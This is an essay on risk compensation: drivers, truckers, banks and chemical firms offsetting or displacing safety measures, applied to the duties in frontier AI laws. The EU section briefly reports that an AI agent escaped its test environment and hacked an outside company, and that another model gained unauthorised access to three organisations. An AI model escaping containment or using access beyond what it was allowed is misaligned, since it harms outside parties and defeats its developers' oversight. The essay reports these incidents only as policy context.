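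The estimates that show no rise are also imprecise. In Anderson and colleagues' main estimate for 1983 to 2019, deaths outside cars fell slightly after primary laws, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 13%. When they grouped all primary laws together, including upgrades, the estimates were more precise and still showed no rise. Full offsetting of belt laws looks unlikely because deaths inside cars clearly fell, but moderate offsetting is still possible.

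### Drivers who bought airbags and antilock brakes

*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) covers 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when drivers could choose whether to have airbags and antilock brakes. Airbags became compulsory in new American cars only with the 1998 model year, and antilock brakes were an optional extra. During the study, 271 drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes.

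Earlier research had found that injury claims rose after cars got airbags and that drivers of these cars were more often at fault in fatal crashes. Harless and Hoffer (2003) point out in *Testing for offsetting behavior and adverse recruitment among drivers of airbag-equipped vehicles* that these findings could mean that airbags made people drive worse or that worse drivers chose airbags. They also questioned whether the rise in claims came from including rental cars.

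To separate the two explanations, Winston and colleagues modelled the purchase and the accidents together. They needed factors that would make a driver more likely to buy the device without affecting how the person drove, so they used insurance discounts for airbags and antilock brakes, and whether the driver had owned another car with the same device. For example, if two equally careful drivers differ only in whether their insurer offers a discount, the discount may explain why only one has an airbag, and any difference in their accidents is then more likely to come from the airbag.

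Married drivers were more likely to buy both devices and college-educated drivers were more likely to buy airbags, while drivers with traffic violations were no more likely to buy either. Winston and colleagues concluded that the buyers were mostly safety-conscious people, though they admitted there is no agreed way to identify such people. They found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips. The buyers, as the study describes them, resemble actor A in the earlier model, who was holding back more than B and so gained more from the safeguard.

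The evidence for this is weak. Nobody measured how the drivers drove, so the conclusion depends on accidents, and only 16 accidents in the sample caused an evident injury or worse. The central estimate is that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by about 20%, but the margin of error runs from about a 70% fall to about a 30% rise. Winston and colleagues note that they can't rule out complete offsetting, and they can't rule out zero offsetting either.

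The offset rate also depends on how much airbags should have reduced injuries. Winston and colleagues first cite federal engineering forecasts of a 20% cut in injuries and a cut of up to 40% in deaths. They later compare their result with a 40% cut in injuries and say that considerable offsetting is "clearly occurring". The central estimate implies an offset rate of 50% if airbags should have cut injuries by 40%, but no offsetting if the expected cut was 20%.

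Maheshri and Winston, two of the three researchers, have since cast doubt on this kind of method. They argue that a driver's temperament affects nearly everything one could use to separate the choice of a device from the way the person drives. Past ownership of an airbag seems especially open to this objection, since a person who has bought two cars with airbags probably cares more about safety than one who has bought none. Maheshri and Winston also criticise studies that include only people who crashed, but the Washington sample avoids that problem because about half of its drivers had no accident. They still cite the Washington study's finding that drivers appeared to offset both devices.

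### Why the two groups are hard to compare

Taken at face value, the road studies suggest that people offset little of a seat belt's benefit when the law makes them wear one, and that some people who choose a safety device offset more. The single-actor model predicts this difference if unwilling users are mostly people who never worried much about accidents. But the difference depends heavily on the Washington study, and the Taiwanese insurance records described earlier are evidence against it. In those records, owners who moved to cars with better brakes were somewhat more likely to see their claims fall.

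Compelled users can also offset a great deal. NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, required its drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. According to Pope and Tollison's 2010 study, quoted by the Fraser Institute, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but the number of accidents per race rose. Racing drivers know exactly what the restraint does and earn their living by beating one another, so competition may explain their response better than compulsion does.

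The belt studies and the Washington study also involve different devices. Drivers may respond more to better brakes, which they can feel working, than to crash protection. If so, buyers of antilock brakes would offset more than compelled belt wearers even if compulsion made no difference. Winston and colleagues cite evidence that taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed other cars more closely, which is a response to the brakes whether or not the drivers had chosen them.

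The methods also differ. Seat belt researchers looked for extra deaths outside the car across whole states, and treated the absence of a clear rise as evidence against offsetting. Winston and colleagues studied a small group of drivers and took it as evidence of offsetting that their accidents did not clearly fall. An imprecise study will therefore tend to find no offsetting with the first method and complete offsetting with the second. Belt laws also gave police a new reason to stop cars, which may have made some drivers more careful and hidden offsetting by others.

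The 1998 airbag requirement allows a better comparison, because the same kind of device went from optional to compulsory. Researchers could compare how driving changed after getting an airbag between people who bought one before they had to and people who got their first only when all new cars came with one. They would still have to allow for differences between older and newer cars, including changes to the airbags themselves.

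## What happened when companies were made to adopt safety measures

Like airbags, electronic logging devices (ELDs) in American trucks went from optional to compulsory, but in this case companies decided when to install them. ELDs connect to the engine and record driving time. Federal hours-of-service rules limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window and also cap their weekly working time. For decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which made violations easy to hide. In 2012 Congress ordered the switch to ELDs.

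The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the transport department's trucking regulator, wrote the detailed rule. Its *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) discusses making exceptions for small businesses and requiring devices only from unsafe trucking companies, but the rule covered nearly all semi-trucks from 18 December 2017, with stricter enforcement from 1 April 2018.

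Many of the largest carriers installed the devices years before the deadline, while many small ones waited for it. The devices made the existing legal limits on drivers' hours harder to break, so they put little burden on carriers whose drivers already complied and much more on carriers whose drivers didn't.

### Fewer hours violations, more unsafe driving

In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) compared small carriers with eight large ones that already had the devices, before and after the deadline. They used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to a summary by the University of Arkansas. Bad weather or heavier traffic should affect both groups, so a change that appears only among small carriers is more likely to come from the rule.

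After the mandate, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, which includes speeding, frequent lane changes and following too closely. Small carriers' crashes didn't fall relative to large carriers' and may have risen.

The three researchers gave more detail on an earlier version of the analysis in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional hours violation, such as a false log, in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators. The share fell to 8.0% in the first few months and to 6.0% under strict enforcement, but unsafe driving and crashes increased.

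| Change from 2017 to 2018 | Owner-operators | Carriers with 2 to 6 trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-driving violations per week | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |
| Crashes per week | +11.6% | Roughly the same rise | Slight fall (not significant) |

Most long-haul drivers earn by the mile. Suppose a driver averages 60 miles an hour at 60 cents a mile. With a paper log, the driver can drive for 12 hours, write down 11 and earn $432 for 720 miles. With a logging device, the driver stops after 11 hours, having earned $396 for 660 miles. To earn $432 in those 11 hours, the driver would have to average about 65.5 miles an hour.

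Speed became more valuable after the mandate because drivers could no longer make up missing miles by driving longer. This matters most to drivers with a fixed delivery time or payments due on the truck. Pay by the mile doesn't explain the speeding by itself, because going one mile an hour faster added just as much to hourly pay before the mandate.

Waiting at warehouses adds to the pressure. A driver who waits five hours for a load has at most nine hours of the 14-hour window left for driving, and can no longer write down a later start time. Large carriers can often keep spare trailers at their customers' sites, so their drivers swap trailers and leave, but small carriers usually can't afford to. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) reports that FMCSA is preparing trials for 2027, including one that would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock.

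### Displacement and offsetting

Drivers took less risk with their hours, which the logging device recorded, and more with their speed, which the rule didn't cover. The device doesn't protect anyone in a crash, so greater safety doesn't explain the speeding. Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", a criminology term for offenders switching to offences that are less closely watched. Actor B in the single-actor model switched to an uncovered substitute for much the same reason.

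Some of the speeding may be ordinary offsetting, since a driver who has slept properly may feel able to drive faster. Studying drivers paid by the hour would help separate the two explanations, because the mandate would give them the same extra rest but they would gain little from speeding.

How much of the safety benefit was lost depends on how many crashes long hours and unsafe driving each cause. This estimate assumes that crashes rise and fall in proportion to violations. If long hours and unsafe driving each cause 10% of single-truck carriers' crashes, the mandate would have prevented 4.3% of their crashes through shorter hours and added 2.6% through unsafe driving, cancelling 60% of the expected gain. If unsafe driving causes three times as many crashes as long hours, the added crashes would equal 181% of those prevented, and the mandate would have made the roads more dangerous.

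The University of Arkansas summary describes the link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes as fairly limited, and the link between unsafe driving and those crashes as much stronger. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Large trucks*, however, calls the share of truck crashes involving fatigue uncertain. It cites a national sample in which drivers with hours or logbook violations were more likely to have triggered the crash.

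### How much the crash data can show

In 2015 the transport department forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. The country had about 174,000 crashes a year involving large trucks and buses over the following years, based on the monthly average in FMCSA's *Effects of the 2020 Hours-of-Service Regulations Report to Congress* (2026), so the department expected a fall of about 1%. The fall should have been larger among small carriers, where hours violations were more common, but it could still be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The lack of a fall in crashes is therefore weak evidence that the drivers' response cancelled the benefit.

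A rise in crashes would be stronger evidence. The 11.6% rise among owner-operators is a raw figure, and they may have driven more in 2018. After adjusting for national spending on freight, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, the researchers found only some evidence of a rise. These adjustments only indirectly track the miles that small carriers drove.

FMCSA defended the rule in *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023). Violations of the driving and working limits fell from 1.19% of driver inspections in December 2017 to about 0.77% in December 2021, and the agency argued that better compliance reduces crashes caused by fatigue. It also said that looser hours rules in 2020, exemptions during the pandemic and a new drug and alcohol database made it difficult to isolate the devices' effect on safety. These changes all came after Scott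 and colleagues' data ended, so they make the later figures harder to interpret but don't weaken the original finding.

The trucking industry had its own objections. Heller and Sanner, in *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, reject the idea that the mandate's overarching goal was to reduce crashes and speeding. Their claim fits poorly with the department's forecast. An analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* raises a more serious challenge. The analyst found that speeding violations across the industry were sharply lower in the eight months after strict enforcement began than in the eight months before, and attributes this to carriers often buying logging devices as part of a larger system that also reports a truck's speed to the office.

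Both findings could be true, because the analyst looked at the whole industry, while Scott and colleagues found the rise among small carriers. An owner who drives the only truck has no manager to check its speed. The analyst's comparison also largely compares autumn and winter with spring and summer, and its "before" period includes more than three months when the mandate was already in force.

National figures since then are inconclusive. FreightWaves' *DOT* reports that the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023, but these figures don't separate small carriers from large ones. Overdrive's *New truck crash stats show safety improved* reports that deaths in crashes involving large trucks fell from 5,959 in 2022 to 5,340 in 2024, but the mandate was in force throughout that period.

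FMCSA's 2026 report found that drivers with an hours violation had 66% higher odds of being in a crash. If the violations caused the crashes, reducing violations should have prevented some of them. But drivers who break the hours limits may also be the ones who speed, in which case stopping them from driving long hours would prevent fewer crashes than if the violations explained the whole difference. FleetOwner's *ATRI launches research framework for trucking regulatory costs and benefits* (2026) reports that a trucking research institute began a new project on the costs and safety benefits of the hours and logging rules only in September 2026.

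### Were small carriers unwilling, or just small?

Even if the large carriers are treated as willing adopters and the small ones as compelled, the difference between them can't be attributed to compulsion alone, because the two groups differed in many other ways. The large carriers had very few hours violations to begin with, and their spare trailers gave them more flexibility. According to the National Academies, owner-operators who lease their services to a carrier earn a higher rate than employees because they have to pay for their trucks, and the higher rate can give them more reason to break safety rules.

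A bigger problem is that the large carriers had switched to the devices years before the data began, so Scott and colleagues didn't observe how those carriers' drivers responded at the time. They may also have sped up for a while. The study estimates the mandate's effect on carriers that hadn't yet adopted the devices, but not the devices' effect on carriers that chose them.

As in the single-actor model, compulsion itself may not have mattered. An owner-operator who regularly drove 12 hours would lose the same hour, and have the same reason to speed, whether the driver chose the device or the law required it. However, few such drivers would have adopted it voluntarily.

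A better comparison would be between small carriers that installed the devices early and similar ones that waited for the deadline. Miller, Bolumole and Schwieterman (2020), in *Electronic Logging Device Compliance of Small and Medium Size Motor Carriers*, studied how carriers of this size complied before the deadline. Researchers could combine installation dates with speeding and crash records, and follow each carrier from before it installed the device. The early adopters would probably still have been more law-abiding, but size would no longer explain the difference.

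### Falsifying the new records

Some carriers found a way to keep driving long hours. In November 2026 FMCSA announced the removal of 133 electronic logging devices from its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) describes the agency's allegations that some providers let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time while the truck was on the road, and that others produced logs in which trucks travelled at up to 130 miles an hour, which made the driving time look shorter. Manufacturers certify their own devices, and the American Trucking Associations wants outside certification instead.

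A driver who tampers with the record takes the same risk as before, so tampering is neither offsetting nor displacement. But successful tampering looks like better compliance, so part of the recorded fall in violations could be false. Tampering may also prevent some displacement, because a driver who can erase an hour has less need to speed. A crackdown on tampering could therefore lead some drivers to speed instead.

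Carriers that tamper with their electronic logging devices (ELDs) seem to be more dangerous in general. Lockridge's *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (2026) describes a Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance study that used data from a three-day inspection campaign in May 2026 and two years of crash records. Carriers that inspectors cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than that of other carriers. The alliance warns that this is only an association.

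### Banks with safer ratios and riskier loans

Companies can also shift risk elsewhere after willingly accepting a safety measure. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the US government invested $205 billion in banks that had applied for help. A bank with more capital can absorb larger losses before it fails, and regulators closely watch the ratio of capital to assets. Duchin and Sosyura (2014) found in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* that this ratio improved at the banks that received support, but they also moved into riskier loans and securities.

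The banks took more risk mostly within the same class of asset, so their capital ratios didn't reflect it. For example, a $200,000 mortgage can count the same whether the borrower earns $100,000 a year or $50,000, though the second borrower is more likely to default. An earlier version of the paper, Duchin and Sosyura's *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2012), compares approved banks with similar banks that the government turned down. Relative to the rejected banks, the approved banks' capital ratio rose by 13.6%, but their default risk rose by 21.4% and the average interest yield on their loans by 23.1%.

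Some banks won approval but never received the money, and they took on a similar amount of extra risk, so extra capital can't explain their behavior. If it explained the other banks' behavior, the offset rate would be above 100%, but Duchin and Sosyura think it more likely that approval led banks to expect another rescue if they got into trouble. An expected rescue resembles the liability insurance in the single-actor model, which reduced the actor's own losses and left everyone else exposed.

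The government didn't approve banks at random, and it may have chosen ones that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura therefore compared banks in similar financial condition. They also used banks' local connections to politicians on the House finance committees, which could affect approval without affecting how a bank lent. Both methods gave much the same result. A later study of bailouts from 1980 to 2014, described in Esade's *Risky business*, also concluded that bailouts encourage banks to take risks.

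### A voluntary programme that may have replaced effort

The American chemical industry's trade association created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had been falling for years, especially after the accident at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. The association required its members to join the programme, but membership in the association was voluntary. The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

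King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted by its size and type of production. Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. After it began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

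The second result loses statistical significance when the analysis compares each company only with itself over time, mainly because few companies joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox advise caution about concluding that the programme did harm, but they are more confident that it didn't speed up its members' improvement. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully than non-members did, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

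If the programme did slow its members down, it was probably because membership relieved outside pressure. King and Lenox describe such programmes as a potential smoke screen that makes it hard for the public to tell careful companies from careless ones. Non-members improved faster after 1990, possibly because critics turned their attention to them. Such a slowdown among members wouldn't be offsetting in the strict sense, because membership didn't itself make pollution less harmful, but it would mean that a voluntary measure can replace the effort it was supposed to represent.

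The carriers that volunteered early to use logging devices already kept to the rules, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies. The difference may come from what each measure required. An accurate logging device is expensive for a carrier that depends on breaking the limits, so the worst offenders avoid it. A programme with no outside checks costs a polluter little and improves its reputation.

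Voluntary programmes can work better when backed by a regulator. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's own safety institute, which the researcher Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessment of a company to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. There were also fewer nuclear companies, and they faced less competition, so the threat of sanctions may not fully explain the institute's success. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that the more successful programmes often have third parties check compliance.

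### When companies are likely to move risk elsewhere

The truck drivers and the banks moved risk under similar conditions. Regulators monitored a narrow target, hours for drivers and a capital ratio for banks, that did not cover a close and profitable substitute. Drivers could make up for lost hours by driving faster to cover more miles, and banks could replace safe mortgages with riskier ones that earned more interest. The chemical companies' programme set no target for emissions, so they could simply do less without looking for a substitute.

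Changing any of these conditions should reduce displacement. When a carrier also monitors speed, drivers have less room to make up time by speeding, which may be why the industry analyst found speeding violations falling overall. Paying drivers by the hour would give them less reason to speed. Regulators could also limit speed directly, but by May 2026 the government had withdrawn a proposal to require speed limiters on heavy vehicles. According to FMCSA's *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026), forcing trucks to go slower than the traffic around them was itself a hazard. The agency also kept the exemption for trucks from before 2000, so carriers may be able to avoid the logging rule by using older trucks. Similarly, if an AI law covers only some of a developer's activities, the developer could shift risk to the others.

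None of these conditions depends on whether a company wanted the safety measure. The banks applied for their capital and still moved to riskier assets. A law-abiding carrier could be forced to install a logging device and have nothing to displace. A mandate makes displacement more likely in one way, because it also covers companies that had avoided the measure because it would reduce their output.

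## What frontier AI laws require, and which duties could be offset

Three American states and the European Union now have laws for developers of the most capable AI models. Some duties in these laws are safeguard duties, which require a developer to reduce a risk. Most are disclosure duties, which require it to report on the risk and its plans. A report doesn't block an attack or fix a model, so it gives the developer no added protection to offset.

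### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, the year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and its approach "very light-touch".

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

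The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

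A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must address ten subjects, including the capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies when a model may have them, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The statute doesn't set the danger thresholds or choose the safeguards. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

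When a frontier developer of any size makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to outsiders, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

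Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

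SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations. A large developer that fails to report, makes a banned statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so one that skips its release report faces no fine under it.

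### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally included a safeguard duty in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after reaching an agreement to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) closely follows California's law and does not ban risky releases.

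New York goes further than California in some ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, including reporting requirements. The office must also agree to any change in the schedule for internal-use summaries. A large developer must file with the office a statement of its ownership and contacts before operating a frontier model in the state.

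The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor can see unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer and can't accept payment that depends on the result. The auditor's report assesses the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting rules. The developer must publish a redacted copy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three states deliberately coordinated their laws, with Illinois contributing the audit requirement.

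| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

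### The EU AI Act

The EU sets lower thresholds. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the European Commission's AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk, which includes serious and potentially widespread harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computing power as posing systemic risk.

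The European Commission's *Article 53* requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

*Article 55* places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from developing, selling or using them. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks. The state laws have no equivalent duty to mitigate risks. They require developers to follow their own plans for reducing risk but don't set a standard for those plans.

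### Choosing how to meet a required duty

The Code of Practice details how to assess and mitigate these risks, which the EU law doesn't specify. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the law. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a framework, decide how much systemic risk they consider acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risk is within that level.

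Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the code. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

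A company that doesn't sign the Code still has the same duties. If Meta offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Comparing Meta with the signatories therefore wouldn't show whether developers respond differently to required and chosen safety measures, because the law requires all of them to mitigate systemic risk. At most, it would show the combined effect of signing the Code and of whatever made some companies willing to sign.

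The EU's duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use these powers when those aren't enough.

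According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that these concerned two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

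### Which duties a developer could offset

| Duty | Law | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report at release | States | Disclosure |
| Summarise risks from internal use | States | Disclosure |
| Report incidents | States and EU | Disclosure |
| Undergo a yearly audit | Illinois | Disclosure |
| Document the model and its training | EU | Disclosure |
| Evaluate the model | EU | Mostly disclosure |
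| Follow its own framework | States | Safeguard, but the developer chooses the content |
| Mitigate systemic risks | EU | Safeguard |
| Protect the model from cyberattack | EU | Safeguard |

Evaluation is hard to classify because a test can show that a model helps people make weapons, but the danger remains until the developer acts on the result.

A safeguard lowers the loss a developer expects from taking risks, but a disclosure duty will probably raise it, if it has any effect, because customers, insurers and courts learn more about the danger. Suppose publishing its risk assessments makes actor B expect a loss of 2 per unit of activity instead of 1. B then cuts its activity from 9 units to 8, and harm falls from 36 to 32.

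The offset rate can't describe this result because the expected gain is zero. If B hadn't changed its behaviour, publishing the assessments would have left harm at 36. Nearly all the benefit of a disclosure duty comes from changes in behaviour, whereas such changes can reduce the benefit of a seat belt. Incident reports are a partial exception, since a prompt warning might help the authorities limit the damage.

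Disclosure could also increase risk-taking if it reassures people too much. If a favourable audit lowers the loss that actor A expects from 4 per unit to 3, A goes from 6 units to 7 and harm rises from 24 to 28. Something similar may have happened in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, where membership seems to have relieved companies of outside pressure. SB 53 limits the problem somewhat, because complying with it doesn't release a developer from duties under other laws. But a clean report could still reassure customers or investors too much.

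The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks is easier to offset. A developer might build a better misuse filter to satisfy the Commission and then use it to justify releasing a stronger model. However, the duty is to reduce risk rather than to install a particular safeguard, so the developer must also mitigate any new risks the stronger model brings. A regulator that could measure risk accurately could therefore prevent most offsetting.

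Under the Code, though, signatories set their own acceptable level of risk. If a developer releases more capable models whenever better safeguards bring risk below that level, it will completely offset every improvement in its safeguards, like the pacing firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### What developers might do about disclosure

A developer can avoid some reports by changing how it uses or releases a model. SB 53 requires a release report only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, so a developer could keep a risky model for its own staff. It could also release many small updates, because its own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to report. Either would be displacement if the developer did it because of the law.

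Developers can also delay or withhold releases in some countries. The research centre GovAI (2026) notes in its introduction to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* that companies have sometimes released models late there or not at all. Regulation is one possible reason. A delay in Europe shifts the remaining risk to places with other rules, though it doesn't necessarily create a new risk there.

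Truck drivers who sped up after the logging mandate had to make up lost miles. Reporting on an AI model burdens its developer much less, unless the report reveals a broken promise or scares off customers, so the developer should feel less pressure to shift risk elsewhere.

Crowding out of voluntary disclosure seems more likely. A developer that used to publish full risk assessments could cut them to the summaries that SB 53 requires. The statute encourages but doesn't require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these disclosures. The ban on misleading statements might also make developers say less, since it covers voluntary statements about catastrophic risk as well as required ones. The good-faith exception should protect honest mistakes, but lawyers may still advise against making voluntary statements.

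Disclosure could also help rivals slow down together, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests, but only if they can see each other's disclosures. The state laws keep the summaries of internal use confidential. This protects trade secrets and security, but a developer can't use the summaries to check whether its rivals are slowing down.

### When the law enforces a company's own promises

The duty to follow a framework makes a developer keep using safeguards it chose itself. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the requirement initially adds little beyond more consistent reporting, but it can constrain them later if they want to do less than they promised.

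Suppose a developer releases a powerful model because a misuse filter makes it safe enough, then weakens the filter six months later because customers find it annoying. The public now has less protection but still faces the risk from the release. A law requiring the developer to keep the filter wouldn't stop it from offsetting the filter by releasing the model. It would prevent the later loss of protection, but only if the developer had committed to the filter in its framework clearly enough for someone to notice a breach.

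The legal penalty also increases the loss a developer can expect from making a promise. Suppose a developer is considering a promise not to release models until an outside team has tested them. The promise would bring goodwill worth 5. There is a 30% chance that a rival's launch will make the developer lose 20 by waiting, and otherwise it loses nothing by waiting. If it broke the promise, it would lose 8 in reputation, so it would break it if the rival launched. The expected loss from promising is therefore 2.4, which is less than the goodwill gained, so the developer makes the promise.

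A legal penalty of 10 raises the total cost of breaking the promise to 18. The developer would still break it after a rival's launch, but the expected cost is now 5.4. That is more than the goodwill is worth, so the developer doesn't make the promise. A penalty of 16 would be enough to make it wait, but the expected cost would be 6, which also exceeds the value of the goodwill. No penalty can get this developer to both make the promise and keep it. A developer that gained more goodwill would respond differently.

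| Legal penalty | Goodwill worth 5 | Goodwill worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Promises, but breaks the promise under pressure | Promises, but breaks the promise under pressure |
| 10 | Doesn't promise | Promises, but breaks the promise under pressure |
| 16 | Doesn't promise | Promises and keeps the promise |

Losing the first developer's promise does little harm, because with or without it the developer would test its models when waiting was free and skip the tests when a rival launched. But developers keep some promises without being legally bound to, and enforcing those promises can make a developer less careful. Suppose there is a 30% chance that waiting will cost 6 and a 30% chance that it will cost 20. With no legal penalty, the promise has an expected cost of 4.2, which is low enough that the developer makes it. The developer then waits if the cost is only 6, because its reputation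 is worth more than that. A penalty of 10 raises the promise's expected cost to 7.2, so the developer makes no promise and skips the tests whether waiting would cost 6 or 20.

The law requires large developers to have a framework, so they can't avoid this problem by not having one. But they can replace a promise of outside testing with a promise to take "appropriate measures". New York requires detail and can write further rules, which could make that substitution harder. The Illinois audits could help by catching broken promises, but they could also encourage vague ones, which are easier to certify.

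California's penalty is probably too small to have much of either effect by itself. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a month's delay to a major release could cost far more. But fines for several violations would add up, and a lawsuit could expose embarrassing documents, so breaking a promise might hurt a developer much more than a single fine would.

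A developer can also change its framework instead of breaking it. SB 53 has no waiting period and doesn't require anyone's approval, so a company under pressure could weaken a promise, release the model and publish its justification within 30 days. This makes developers less afraid of promising too much, but it also makes their promises less reliable. The law mainly prevents a company from quietly abandoning a promise while still claiming to follow it.

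### The case for trusting and verifying

The strategy behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends it and advises California on how to carry it out. Governments could lock in bad rules if they act too early, they write, but could leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, because they have most of the technical knowledge, and requires them to disclose evidence that governments can check and use to write better laws.

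Some people who are wary of regulation support this approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is somewhat persuasive for offsetting too. A rule that named a particular filter in 2025 could have been obsolete by 2026, while developers still cited it as a reason to release stronger models.

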